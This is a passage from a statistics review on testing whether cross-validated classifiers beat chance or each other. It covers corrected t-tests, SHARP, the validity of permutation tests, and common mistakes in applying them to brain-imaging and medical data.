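4. Repeat this J times with new halves. The simulations used 60 repetitions of 5-fold or 30 of 10-fold.

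Within a repetition the halves have no cases in common, so their two results are independent. Results from different repetitions share cases and have some correlation ρ, which the test assumes is the same for every such pair. If σ² is the variance of one half's result, the overall average D̄ has variance

σ²(1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The paired halves provide information that ordinary cross-validation lacks. The difference between the two results in a repetition has a true mean of zero and a variance of 2σ², so the average squared difference gives an estimate of σ². The more strongly the repetitions are correlated, the less the sum of the two results varies between them. The sample variance of this sum has an expected value of 2σ²(1 − 2ρ), so comparing it with the estimate of σ² gives an estimate of ρ.

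For example, suppose the average squared difference over 60 repetitions is 72 and the sample variance of the sums is 7.2. Then σ² is 36 and ρ is 0.45, which gives D̄ a standard error of 4.0 points. An average difference of 5 points would not be significant (p = 0.21), however many repetitions the researcher added. Zeng and colleagues fit σ² and ρ by maximum likelihood, assuming no real difference, and compare the result with a normal distribution.

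SHARP's false-positive rate was clearly above 5% in almost none of the 420 scenarios. To measure power, labels were permuted in only one of the two copies, so that the model trained on the clean copy was truly better. The 5-fold version of SHARP detected this difference more often than any other valid test, and on average 27.8 percentage points more often than the 5×2 t-test. The corrected t-test was nearly as powerful, and matched SHARP in the alternative simulations.

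| Test | Assumption about the scores | Scenarios with a rate clearly above 5% | Share of cohort used to train each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test, one run of 10-fold | Independent | About 64% | 90% |
| Paired t-test, 30 repetitions of 10-fold | Independent | 100% | 90% |
| Corrected t-test, 5-fold | Correlation of 0.2 | 19% | 80% |
| Corrected t-test, 10-fold | Correlation of 0.1 | 44% | 90% |
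| 5×2 t-test | Little correlation between halves | Almost none | 50% |
| SHARP, 5-fold | Equal correlation between repetitions | Almost none | 40% |

The last column shows SHARP's main weakness. With 100 patients, each model trains on only 40, and the comparison may turn out differently when models train on 90. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative for small cohorts. They report that their conclusions about both tests held at every sample size, but their smallest samples had 100 cases, so a researcher with 40 patients has no direct evidence for either test. If people contribute several samples each, all of a person's samples must go into the same half, or the results from the two halves are no longer independent.

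### Tests against a fixed value

The same problem arises when a study compares one model with a fixed number. In *CLSP-REQA*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted epileptic seizures from the brain-wave recordings of 23 patients. They divided the patients into five folds and trained the model five times per fold with different random seeds, which gave 25 values for the area under the ROC curve. They ran a one-sided Wilcoxon test on all 25 values and found them significantly above 0.69, the result of an earlier system on the same recordings.

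The five values within a fold come from the same test patients, and the paper warns that they are not independent. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the five fold averages, which ranged from 0.715 to 0.766. All five exceed 0.69, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, the smallest this test can give for five averages. A two-sided test could not have reached significance.

They treat the five averages as independent, but any two of the five training sets share about three quarters of their patients. The corrected t-test allows for some of this dependence. The five averages have a mean of 0.7432 and a standard deviation of 0.0220, so the standard error is 0.0220 × √(1/5 + 1/4) = 0.0148. The mean is 0.0532 above 0.69, which gives t = 0.0532/0.0148 = 3.6 and a one-sided p-value of 0.011. The mean is therefore significantly above 0.69 if 0.69 is treated as a fixed value. But 0.69 is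 an estimate from 23 patients, and none of these tests allows for its error. Running both systems on the same folds would allow for that error.

The linear classifier from the earlier variance calculation gives an idea of how well the correction carries over to tests against chance. On shuffled labels, its scores on two folds from the same run have a correlation of about 0.64/(K − 1), or 0.07 for 10 folds and 0.16 for 5. The table shows the resulting false-positive rates for one-sided tests at the 5% level, assuming the fold scores are normally distributed around 50%.

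| Design | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, one run | 10% | 4% |
| 10-fold, 30 repetitions | 40% | 7% |
| 5-fold, one run | 10% | 4% |
| 5-fold, 60 repetitions | 43% | 6% |

The corrected test's false-positive rate is much closer to 5% than the ordinary test's, but it still depends on the cross-validation design. With 2 folds and 150 repetitions, it would be about 1%. These rates are for one simple classifier and may differ for others. In the study of 40 people, the correction raises the p-value from 0.0497 to 0.11, close to the binomial test's 0.134.

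The 5×2 and SHARP formulas also work with accuracy minus 50% instead of a difference between models, but Zeng and colleagues tested them only on comparisons between models. A classifier trained on 16 or 20 of 40 people also has little chance of showing a real effect. Researchers testing against chance can avoid this problem with a permutation test, which can use the study's own cross-validation design.

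## The permutation test: procedure, proof and power

A permutation test needs no formula for the variance of accuracy, because the reruns on shuffled labels show directly how much accuracy varies by chance. It has six steps:

1. Run the complete cross-validation on the real labels, with all K folds and R repetitions, and record the accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels of the whole data set.
3. Rerun everything on the shuffled labels, including the division into folds, any feature selection and the choice of classifier settings, and record the accuracy.
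4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled accuracies.
5. Count the shuffled accuracies that are at least as high as the real one, and call this number b.
6. Calculate the p-value, p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If the real accuracy is an average over ten repetitions, each shuffled accuracy has to be an average over ten repetitions too.

For the study of 40 people, with one run of cross-validation and B = 999, the table shows roughly what to expect if shuffled accuracies have 1.64 times the binomial variance, as they do for the simple linear classifier discussed earlier.

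| Correct labels | Shuffled runs at least as good (b) | Permutation p-value | Binomial p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 87 | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| 27 | 54 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| 28 | 32 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 29 | 18 | 0.019 | 0.003 |

A result needs at least 28 correct predictions to be significant under the permutation test, two more than under the binomial test. The permutation p-value varies a little with the random shuffles drawn. With 28 correct predictions, another 999 shuffles would usually give a p-value between 0.022 and 0.044.

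### Why the false-positive rate cannot exceed 5%

The proof requires the labels to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable when there is no real effect. It also requires the procedure to treat real and shuffled labels identically.

Exchangeable labels do not have to be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives drawing without replacement as an example. The labels in a study with exactly 20 patients and 20 controls follow the same pattern. If the first person is a patient, the chance that the second is also a patient drops from 1/2 to 19/39, but every ordering of the labels is equally probable.

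If the 40 scans are held fixed and have nothing to do with the diagnosis, the real labelling is a random draw from all possible orderings of the 40 labels. Each shuffle is another independent draw from these orderings, because a random shuffle is equally likely to produce any order, whatever order it starts from. With B = 999, there are therefore 1,000 independent draws from the same distribution, including the real labelling. The same procedure converts each labelling into an accuracy, so the real accuracy is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 in the list.

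Let r be the number of accuracies in the list that are at least as high as a given accuracy, including that accuracy itself. For the real accuracy, r = b + 1, so the result is significant at the 5% level if r is at most 50. Suppose m of the 1,000 accuracies have an r of at most 50. All m are at least as high as the lowest of them, so the lowest has an r of at least m, and m cannot be more than 50. The real accuracy is therefore one of these m with a probability of at most 50/1,000, or 5%.

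This argument does not depend on the cohort size, the number of folds, the number of repetitions or the classifier. Fold dependence may change how much the accuracies vary, but it affects all 1,000 in the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any exchangeable data and any statistic, so it also holds for the area under the ROC curve or any other score.

The added 1s in the formula are necessary because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the p-value could otherwise be exactly zero when there is no effect. With 100 shuffles and p = b/100, a result is significant at the 5% level if b is 5 or less, which happens in up to 6/101, or 5.9%, of null studies. At the stricter 0.1% level, b has to be 0, which happens in about 1% of null studies, ten times the nominal rate.

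### Ties and very small cohorts

The false-positive rate is exactly 5% only if no two accuracies are equal. In the example, 27 correct labels give p = 0.055 and 28 give p = 0.033. A result is therefore significant only with 28 or more correct, which happens in about 3.2% of null studies. Averaging over repetitions makes ties rarer, which is consistent with the false-positive rates of 4% to 5% that Noirhomme and colleagues measured.

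In a tiny cohort, ties can make significance impossible. With three patients and three controls, there are 20 possible labellings. Swapping "patient" and "control" throughout does not change the leave-one-out accuracy of a classifier that treats the two classes alike, so at least two labellings always share the highest accuracy. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, even if the classifier gets everyone right. More shuffles do not help, because about one in ten of them reproduces the real labelling or its mirror image. With four people in each group, there are 70 labellings and the two smallest possible p-values are 2/70 (0.029) and 4/70 (0.057), so the false-positive rate at the 5% level is at most 2.9%.

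A randomised test can bring the rate up to exactly 5%. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a version in which a result just short of significance still counts as significant with probability

(α − share of shuffled accuracies above the real one)/(share equal to it),

where α is the nominal level. For 27 correct labels in the example, this is (0.05 − 0.032)/0.022, or about 82%. But few researchers would want a random number to decide whether their finding is significant, and in the simulations by Rosenblatt and colleagues the gain in power was small.

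### Two null hypotheses

Golland and Fischl (2003) applied the permutation test to classifiers of brain images in a conference paper, also called *Permutation Tests for Classification*. Researchers had already used permutations to test single points or clusters in brain images. Golland and Fischl instead tested the accuracy of a classifier that used all the measurements at once. Their null hypothesis was that the chosen family of classifiers cannot learn to predict the labels from the given training set.

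Their main example compared the thickness of the cortex in 50 people with Alzheimer-type dementia and 50 healthy people of similar age. They trained a linear support vector machine on 40 people and tested it on 10, 20 or 40 others, averaging over 1,000 random splits. They repeated this with 10,000 relabellings. Accuracy was about 70% for every test set size, but the p-value fell from 0.17 with 10 test cases to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40.

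These p-values are close to the binomial probabilities of getting at least 7 of 10, 14 of 20 and 28 of 40 right, which are 0.17, 0.06 and 0.008. This suggests that Golland and Fischl compared the average accuracy with the spread of accuracies from single splits. An average over 1,000 splits varies much less than the accuracy from one split, so comparing it with the spread of such averages would have given smaller p-values. Their formula also omitted the added 1s, but with 10,000 relabellings that raises the false-positive rate only from 5% to 5.01%.

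In their longer memo, Mukherjee and colleagues applied the test to nine data sets from brain imaging and gene studies. In one, predictions of whether a breast tumour would spread were 61% accurate in 78 patients, with a p-value of 0.15. They recommend reading the p-value together with the accuracy, because a small p-value can come from a few cases in well-separated classes or from many cases in classes that overlap heavily.

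In 2010, Ojala and Garriga added a second permutation test to the usual one. The null hypothesis of the usual test is that features and labels are unrelated. The null hypothesis of the second is that the features are independent of each other within each class. To test it, the researcher keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the values of each feature separately among people of the same class. This preserves each feature's relation to the diagnosis but removes the relations between features within each class.

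Suppose a study measures two brain regions. In patients, both are active or both are inactive, with equal probability. In controls, exactly one is active, with either equally likely. Neither region alone predicts the diagnosis, but a classifier that uses both can be right every time. Shuffling the labels lowers its accuracy to about 50%, so the first test is significant. Shuffling each region's values within the classes does the same, so the second test is also significant, and the classifier must be using the relation between the regions.

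If the disease instead raises activity in each region independently, only the first test should be significant, because the classifier does about equally well after the second kind of shuffling. A simpler method that considers each region separately would probably be enough. A non-significant result in the second test therefore does not mean the classifier is guessing.

### Is one cohort enough for a null distribution?

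Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, object that the shuffled accuracies all come from one cohort. They simulated many laboratories that each recruit a new cohort from two identical populations, and the accuracies were spread symmetrically around 50%. When they instead shuffled the labels of a single cohort 100 times, the distribution of accuracies was lopsided and not centred on 50%. They conclude that permutation tests give too many false positives or too many false negatives, depending on the direction of the shift.

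The permutation test is still valid when the arrangement of the scans makes the shuffled accuracies lopsided, because the real accuracy comes from the same cohort and has the same lopsided distribution when there is no effect. With the nearest-neighbour classifier under leave-one-out, for example, the null distribution should be wider for a cohort with 70% of its people in mutual nearest-neighbour pairs than for one with 50%. Shuffling each cohort's own labels gives the correct width, whereas a null distribution averaged over laboratories would be too narrow for the first cohort and too wide for the second.

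In other simulations, Gorriz and colleagues kept one cohort and its labels fixed and divided it into new folds 100 times. The share of significant results is then not the false-positive rate, because the 5% limit applies to the average over possible labellings, not to each labelled cohort. The labels of some null cohorts match a pattern in the features by chance, and those cohorts will give a significant result with most choices of folds. Other null cohorts will almost never give one.

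For the linear classifier in 10-fold cross-validation, accuracies from two random splits of the same labelled cohort have a correlation of 1.29/1.64, or 0.79. If the false-positive rate is 5% overall, about one null cohort in six gives a significant result in more than 5% of its possible splits, and about one in thirty does so in more than half.

Gorriz and colleagues also report rates above 5% for simulations with a new cohort each time, although the proof shows that a correctly run test cannot have a true rate above 5% in that case. Their formula for the p-value uses b instead of b + 1 in the numerator, which allows a rate of up to 5.9% with 100 shuffles. Chance may also have contributed, since they used 100 cohorts in many settings. With that many cohorts, a test with a true rate of 5% gives eight or more false positives 13% of the time. Neither the formula nor chance explains rates that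 are consistently too high. Rosenblatt and colleagues and Noirhomme and colleagues used at least 1,000 data sets per setting and found no such excess.

The evidence Gorriz and colleagues give from real brain scans is weak too. After shuffling the diagnoses of 400 people, they still found a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between the groups, and took this as a sign that the null distribution was wrong. A difference this small is normal after shuffling, because two random groups of 200 differ by 0.08 standard deviations on average in a single feature, ignoring direction.

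As an additional safeguard, they propose a test based on an upper bound for the classifier's true error rate. If E is the cross-validated error rate, the bound is

E + the minimum over λ > ½ of [E + 2λ²(D + ln(1/η))/n]/(2λ − 1).

Here D grows with the squared weights of a linear classifier, and the bound fails with probability at most η. The test reports an effect only if the bound is at most 50%. Gorriz and colleagues set η to 0.5. For 40 people, the test then requires 29 correct labels if D is 1 and 33 if D is 3. The permutation test in the example requires 28.

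In the simulations, this test's false-positive rate stayed below 5% when there was no effect. The bound does not guarantee this, because with η = 0.5 it only has to hold half the time. The rate is low because the bound is loose, which also reduces power. When each group was a mixture of clusters, the test needed about 200 cases to detect a difference of four standard deviations. D also depends on the units of measurement, since dividing every feature by ten means that the same classifier needs weights ten times as large.

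The objection is more convincing as a warning about what a significant result means. In a simulation with 20 cases and a true accuracy of about 90%, Gorriz and colleagues found that different laboratories could easily get 85% or 95%. A permutation test does not reduce this uncertainty. Golland and Fischl had already cautioned in 2003 that their test does not show how well the estimated error rate will generalise.

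That the result depends on the split is also a good reason to fix the number of repetitions in advance and average over them. A researcher who tried ten random splits and reported only the best would have a false-positive rate of about 16% with the linear classifier, unless they also took the best of ten for each shuffle of the labels.

### Choosing folds and repetitions for power

Because the permutation test is valid for any number of folds and repetitions, researchers can choose the design with the most power. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (Valente et al., 2021) compared designs for multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA), which trains classifiers on patterns of brain activity. It used simulated data and brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. Repeated split-half (2-fold) cross-validation had the most power, although its accuracy was slightly lower.

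A lower accuracy can be more significant if accuracies under shuffled labels vary less. For the linear classifier with many features, the earlier variance formulas give the accuracy a cohort of 100 needs for significance at the 5% level, ignoring ties. When the effect is weak, this classifier's expected accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of training cases. Together, these results give the size of a leave-one-out study with the same power.

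| Design for 100 cases | Accuracy needed, one run | Accuracy needed, many repetitions | Equivalent leave-one-out cohort, one run | Equivalent leave-one-out cohort, many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 60.5% | 56.6% | 71 | 113 |
| 5-fold | 60.5% | 58.6% | 90 | 110 |
| 10-fold | 60.5% | 59.3% | 95 | 108 |
| Leave-one-out | 60.5% | no new splits possible | 100 | no new splits possible |

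In a single run, all designs need the same accuracy to reach significance, so those with the largest training sets have the most power. This agrees with Ali and Olivetti, who missed fewer effects as they increased the number of folds. With many repetitions the order reverses, and 2-fold cross-validation has the most power, as Valente and colleagues found. Its advantage over repeated 10-fold is small, equivalent to adding about five people per 100. This advantage could disappear with a classifier that learns little from half the cohort, so repeated 5-fold may be safer for very small cohorts.

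Mukherjee and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2003. When they varied the size of the training set in the dementia data and tested on everyone else, the p-value was lowest with 50 people in each set. When they classified two types of leukaemia in 73 samples, the p-value was lowest with 28 training cases. They recommended at least ten test cases per split and advised against leave-one-out, which they found extremely noisy.

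Valente and colleagues also recommend recording many short scanning runs instead of a few long ones, probably because scans from the same run have to stay together when the data are divided. Four runs can be split into equal halves in only three ways, but eight can be split in 35, so repeated splitting can average over more divisions.

### Better statistics than accuracy

Even with the best choice of folds, accuracy uses the data inefficiently. It counts a narrow miss the same as a bad mistake, and cross-validation never trains on the whole cohort. If the question is only whether two groups differ, no classifier is needed. A location test compares the average features of the groups directly. The best known is Hotelling's, whose statistic is proportional to

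T² = (x̄₁ − x̄₀)′ S⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₀),

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the lists of feature averages in the two groups and S is the estimated covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The researcher can use T² in the permutation test in place of accuracy. Each shuffle then takes one short calculation instead of a complete cross-validation.

Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated cohorts of 40 cases with 23 features, where one group's averages were shifted by a quarter or half a standard deviation. S then contains 276 separate numbers, too many to estimate well from 40 cases, so they included versions of Hotelling's test that simplify or stabilise S. These versions detected the shift more often than any test based on accuracy. They also calculated that, in large samples, testing the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis on a held-out half of the data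 needs at least 6.3 times as many cases as Hotelling's test to reach the same power.

The same pattern appeared in real brain scans from about 200 people who each listened to 20 voices and 20 other sounds. With the same permutations and the same correction for testing many regions, a location test detected 1,232 regions that responded differently to voices, and an accuracy test detected 441. Both tests detected 399 of these regions. Nobody knows which regions truly respond differently, so the counts alone do not prove that the location test has higher power, but they agree with the simulations.

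The advantage was smaller when the noise had many extreme values, and neither kind of test was clearly better when the groups differed along directions in which the features vary little. A location test on the original features also cannot detect the pattern in the example with two brain regions, because each region is active equally often in patients and controls. Rosenblatt and colleagues reply that researchers can first transform the features, as a nonlinear classifier does, and then compare averages. A new feature that records whether the two regions are both active or both inactive would be enough here, but the researcher has to think of it or use a general method that covers many such combinations.

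A study of whether a scan can diagnose a disease still has to test the classifier itself. For such studies, Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend replacing K-fold cross-validation with the leave-one-out bootstrap. The researcher draws as many people as the cohort contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% not at all. The researcher then trains the classifier on the people drawn and tests it on the rest. After repeating this many times, the researcher calculates the share of correct predictions for each person and averages these shares over the cohort.

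The bootstrap had more power than a single run of 4-fold cross-validation, and more with 50 draws than with 10, but location tests were still more powerful. Rosenblatt and colleagues attribute the bootstrap's gain to fewer ties. But breaking ties at random had helped only a little, so much of the gain probably comes from averaging over many training sets, as in repeated cross-validation. They did not compare the bootstrap with repeated split-half, so it is unclear which has more power.

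## Mistakes that make a permutation test invalid

The proof that a permutation test controls its false-positive rate assumes that the labels are exchangeable and that real and shuffled labels are analyzed with the same procedure. Many published tests violate one of these assumptions, often to save computing time. Most of these errors make p-values too small, but a few make them too large.

### Labels shuffled inside the cross-validation

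A correct test shuffles the labels before splitting the data into folds, and each case keeps its new label throughout the cross-validation. Etzel and Braver, in *MVPA permutation schemes* (2013), call this the dataset-wise scheme. In the fold-wise scheme, the researcher relabels the cases separately for every fold.

Etzel's blog post about the paper *MVPA Permutation Schemes* (2013) describes a volunteer who completes three scanning runs, each with three blocks of task A and three of task B. Cross-validation leaves out one run at a time. Each run's six labels have 20 possible orders. Under the dataset-wise scheme, run 1 gets one of these orders and keeps it in both training and testing. Under the fold-wise scheme, run 1 can have one order when it is used to train the classifier for testing on run 2, and another when the test is on run 3.

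Either scheme can also relabel only the training data and leave the true labels on the test data. Etzel applied all four variants to simulated data and gives these p-values for the first two data sets:

| Labels shuffled | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset-wise, training and test | 0.013 | 0.061 |
| Dataset-wise, training only | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Fold-wise, training and test | 0.001 | 0.032 |
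| Fold-wise, training only | 0.005 | 0.028 |

In the second data set, only the first variant gives a non-significant result. Two data sets cannot show which variant is right, and Etzel recommended the first mainly because it keeps most of the structure of the real analysis. Valente and colleagues later compared permutation strategies in larger simulations and reported in *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* that the only valid strategy is to rerun the entire cross-validation on each permuted data set.

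The covariance formula for held-out predictions explains why the other variants fail. Mutual influence widens the distribution of accuracies only if each person has the same label in training and in testing. If the two labels are unrelated, the influence averages out, and the accuracies from a single run vary about as much as they would if the predictions were independent coin tosses. The permutation test then has roughly the same null distribution as the binomial test.

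The table gives the resulting false-positive rates for the simple linear classifier with many features and 10-fold cross-validation, using a normal approximation that ignores ties.

| Labels shuffled | One run | Ten repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the split, for training and testing | 5% | 5% |
| Before the split, but for training only or testing only | 10% | 11% |
| Again in every fold of every repetition | 10% | 33% |

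The last variant gets worse with repetition because the effects of the fresh labels in each fold average out, which narrows the null distribution and pushes the false-positive rate toward 50%. Shuffling only the training labels is also worse than the binomial test in some designs. With many repetitions of 2-fold cross-validation, the binomial test is conservative for this classifier, but the training-only permutation test has a false-positive rate of about 12%.

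In an audit, these mistakes produce too many p-values near 0 and near 1. Shuffling before the split fixes them and usually requires moving only one line of code.

The one exception is when the training and test data are separate data sets. No case is then used for both training and testing, so there is no mutual influence to preserve, and Etzel notes that shuffling the labels of only one set may be preferable.

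Shuffling only the training labels remains a common mistake. The built-in permutation test of *MVPANI*, a toolkit for analysing brain scans, does this. *An explainable machine learning model based on multidimensional task-state electroencephalography* also does it when using brain waves to identify children with both attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and dyslexia. Hebart's NIMH course slides, *Statistics for MVPA*, list training-only, test-only and fold-by-fold shuffling as invalid.

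### Dependent cases shuffled one at a time

In Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulated scans, neighbouring time points had similar signals because blood flow responds slowly. They also usually had the same label because the tasks came in blocks. If the classifier got one time point right, it tended to get its neighbours right too, so the accuracy varied widely between data sets.

*The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* compares two ways of shuffling labels. A global permutation shuffles the labels of individual time points, which breaks up the blocks. Correct predictions then no longer come in clusters, so the null distribution is too narrow and the test gives too many false positives. A block permutation shuffles whole blocks of labels and keeps the number of blocks per class equal. With this test, 5% of 1,000 null data sets gave significant results.

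*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) measured how block length affects the false-positive rate of a permutation test for a change in a series of observations. Shuffling single observations gave a significant result in 48.8% of 1,000 series with no change. Shuffling blocks of 5 observations lowered the rate to 10.4%, blocks of 10 to 7.3%, blocks of 15 to 5.5% and blocks of 20 to 4.5%. Longer blocks also lowered the test's power, since the series could be cut into only six blocks of 20.

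*DOMIC* (2026), which concerns change points, proves that if single observations are exchangeable, permuting them in blocks can reduce the test's power but doesn't make it invalid. The proof requires a block length fixed in advance, so a researcher can't simply pick the length that gives the best result. Neighbouring blocks can also still depend on each other, in which case block permutation is only approximately valid.

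In studies of people, the unit to shuffle depends on whether the label varies between people or within them. A diagnosis that is the same for all of a person's samples should be shuffled between people, not between samples. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) tested this for PERMANOVA, which compares groups of samples by the distances between them. For variables that were constant within a person, unrestricted shuffling produced too many false positives, while shuffling between people gave evenly spread p-values.

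Task labels vary within each scanning run, so they should be shuffled only within runs. Hebart warns that if labels are shuffled across runs, a classifier may learn to recognise runs instead of tasks. If neighbouring scans depend on each other, the only change Hebart allows within a run is swapping the two labels throughout.

A permutation test can have very few labellings to draw on if each run can be labelled in only two ways. Eight runs then give 2⁸, or 256, labellings. Each usually has a mirror image with the same accuracy, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. With five runs it is 2/32, or 0.063, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

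Restricting the shuffles can itself cause errors. The standard proof of validity requires that doing one allowed reordering after another gives a reordering that is also allowed. Swaps within runs meet this condition, but *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) points out that many restricted sets do not. For example, balanced permutation, in which exactly half the patients and half the controls exchange labels, leaves out every labelling that resembles the real one. For a one-sided comparison of two group averages in 40 people, I estimate that this raises the false-positive rate only from 5% to about 5.4%, but the relative error is larger at stricter significance levels.

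An audit that also shuffles single time points misses this mistake, because the audited data lack the clusters that cause it.

### Selection left out of the shuffled runs

Baygin and colleagues generated 10,000 random variables for 60 cases with random labels. They picked the variables that best matched the labels, then cross-validated a support vector machine on those variables alone and got 93.3% accuracy. When they repeated the selection within each training set, accuracy was 51.7% (31 of 60).

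Suppose a researcher tests the 93.3% with a permutation test but shuffles the labels only after selecting the variables. The selected variables have no special relation to the new labels, so the shuffled accuracies lie around 50% and the p-value is as small as possible. Nearly every null data set of this kind would give a significant result.

If the researcher instead repeats the faulty selection for each shuffle, still using all 60 labels, the shuffled accuracies will also be around 93%. The p-value is then valid, but the reported accuracy is far too high. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that, in general, a bias does not invalidate a permutation test if it affects all permutations equally. Selecting features within the training folds, and repeating this for every shuffle, gives both a valid p-value and an accuracy that is not inflated by the selection.

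Choosing the best of several classifiers by their cross-validated accuracy also inflates that accuracy. Boulesteix and Strobl, in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009), applied 124 variants of ten classification methods to gene-activity data from studies of colon and prostate cancer. They shuffled the labels 20 times and recorded the lowest cross-validated error rate among the variants each time. The median lowest error rate was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data, equivalent to apparent accuracies of 69% and 59%.

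Those figures are classifier error rates, not false-positive rates. The colon figure is also less impressive than it looks, because that data set has 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones, so always guessing "tumour" already gives an error rate of 35%. Still, a researcher who compared the best variant's accuracy with shuffled runs of that variant alone would be comparing the highest of several accuracies with accuracies that weren't selected for being the highest.

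Alve simulated studies of 40 people to measure how often a permutation test gives a false positive when it shuffles labels only for the best of several candidate pipelines. With eight candidates, this happened in 24% of null data sets, compared with 4% when the whole search was repeated for each shuffle. With four candidates, the rates were 10% and 3%. Eight independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 34% of the time, but candidates that analyse the same people are not independent. The simulation was small, and the 24% probably represents 6 of 25 data sets, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 45%.

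Alve also compared the two versions on real recordings of wrist movement from 23 people with depression and 32 controls. Repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the null distribution from 0.676 to 0.715, measured as the area under the ROC curve. This comparison used only 23 shuffles, so the percentile depends on the two or three highest values. Both versions gave a p-value of 1/24 (0.042) because the real result, 0.928, was higher than every shuffled one. A real result of 0.70 could have been significant without the repeated search but not with it.

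When a test uses the highest score found in a search, that score should be compared with the highest scores from the same search on null data. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, thresholds that were correct for one change point chosen in advance had false-positive rates of 30% to 51% when applied to the highest score over all possible change points. Comparing that score with the highest scores from null series reduced the rates to 4% to 6%.

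Searching over the number of folds or repetitions also makes the test invalid. Suppose a researcher runs 2-fold, 5-fold, 10-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation once each, calculates a valid permutation p-value for each, and reports the smallest. For the linear classifier, the false-positive rate is then roughly 12%. Adding repetitions until the result becomes significant is the same kind of mistake.

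The researcher can repair this by running all four designs on every shuffle, using the same shuffled labels for each design. For each labelling, including the real one, the researcher ranks each accuracy among those from the same design and keeps the best of the four ranks. The p-value is the proportion of all labellings, including the real one, whose best rank is at least as good as the real labelling's. The ranks and the p-value use the same shuffles, so the researcher doesn't need a second round of shuffling.

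*Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* correctly accounted for its search over ten feature-selection settings by keeping the highest of the ten accuracies in each of 10,000 permutations. However, it relabelled the training cases again in every fold, so its null distribution was probably too narrow.

Steps that do not use the labels need not be repeated for each shuffle. According to *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), researchers may choose a test's settings in advance or from the pooled data without labels. If they choose settings that favour the observed labels, they have to repeat that choice for every shuffle.

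Comparing two published p-values doesn't always show the effect of feature selection. *Radiomic Features of MRI Subcompartments Associate with Angiogenic and Inflammatory Transcriptomic Programs* relates brain-tumour scans to gene activity. For one group of genes, its permutation test with preselected features gave p = 0.055, and a test that repeated the selection gave p = 0.008. Leaving selection out of a permutation test normally makes the p-value smaller. Here it was larger, but the two tests used different statistics, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of selection.

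An audit reveals a missing selection step only if every round includes the search as well as the permutation test.

### Real and shuffled runs that differ

Stratifying the folds also uses the labels, though less obviously. In the study of 40 people, if the folds stay the same after shuffling, one might contain six people labelled "patient" and two labelled "control" instead of four of each. This leaves the training set unbalanced, which pushes accuracy below 50%, as it does under leave-one-out. The folds are still balanced for the real labels, so accuracy on those is not lowered in this way and p-values tend to be too small.

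Alve first made this mistake with the wrist-movement data, and the null distribution had a mean of 0.471. Building new folds for every shuffle raised the mean to 0.499 according to the paper's text, or 0.490 according to its table. With the table's standard deviation of 0.105, the larger shift, 0.028, would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%. The highest value in the null distribution also fell, from 0.821 to 0.709, which suggests that the old distribution was too wide as well as too low. The real effect on the false-positive rate may therefore have been smaller.

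Rosenblatt and colleagues mention an easier repair: shuffling the features instead of the labels. Each fold keeps its four "patient" and four "control" places, and the researcher randomly assigns the 40 scans to these places. This keeps the folds balanced without rebuilding them.

A permutation test can keep the same folds in every permutation if they were drawn without using the labels. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) reran all its tuning in each of 200 permutations but kept its predefined folds, which is valid if the researchers drew them without regard to disease severity.

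Using different numbers of cross-validation repetitions for the real and shuffled labels can cause larger errors. If the real accuracy is an average over many repetitions and each shuffled accuracy comes from a single run, the null distribution is too wide and the test is conservative. Golland and Fischl's p-values from 2003 seem to have this problem. If the real accuracy comes from a single run and each shuffled accuracy is an average, the null distribution is too narrow and the test gives too many false positives. The table shows both errors for the linear classifier.

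| Folds | Real: many repetitions; shuffled: one run | Real: one run; shuffled: many repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 5 | 2% | 9% |
| 10 | 3% | 7% |

In an audit, p-values from the conservative version cluster in the middle of the histogram, and those from the other version cluster at both ends.

Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, trained classifiers to recognise malaria-infected red blood cells in 27,558 images from 200 patients. Their permutation test differed in several ways from the cross-validation that produced their best-known result, an accuracy of 94.6%. The cross-validation used 20 folds, kept each patient's cells together, and tuned the classifier separately in each fold. The permutation test used 5 folds, fixed the classifier's settings at those chosen most often with the real labels, and shuffled the labels of individual cells across all patients.

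Using 5 folds instead of 20 probably makes little difference to the null distribution, as with a single run of the linear classifier. The smaller training sets would lower the accuracy if there were a real signal, but shuffled labels contain none. Fixing the settings should not shift the mean either, because the real analysis tuned them without using the test patients. It could widen or narrow the spread, depending on the classifier.

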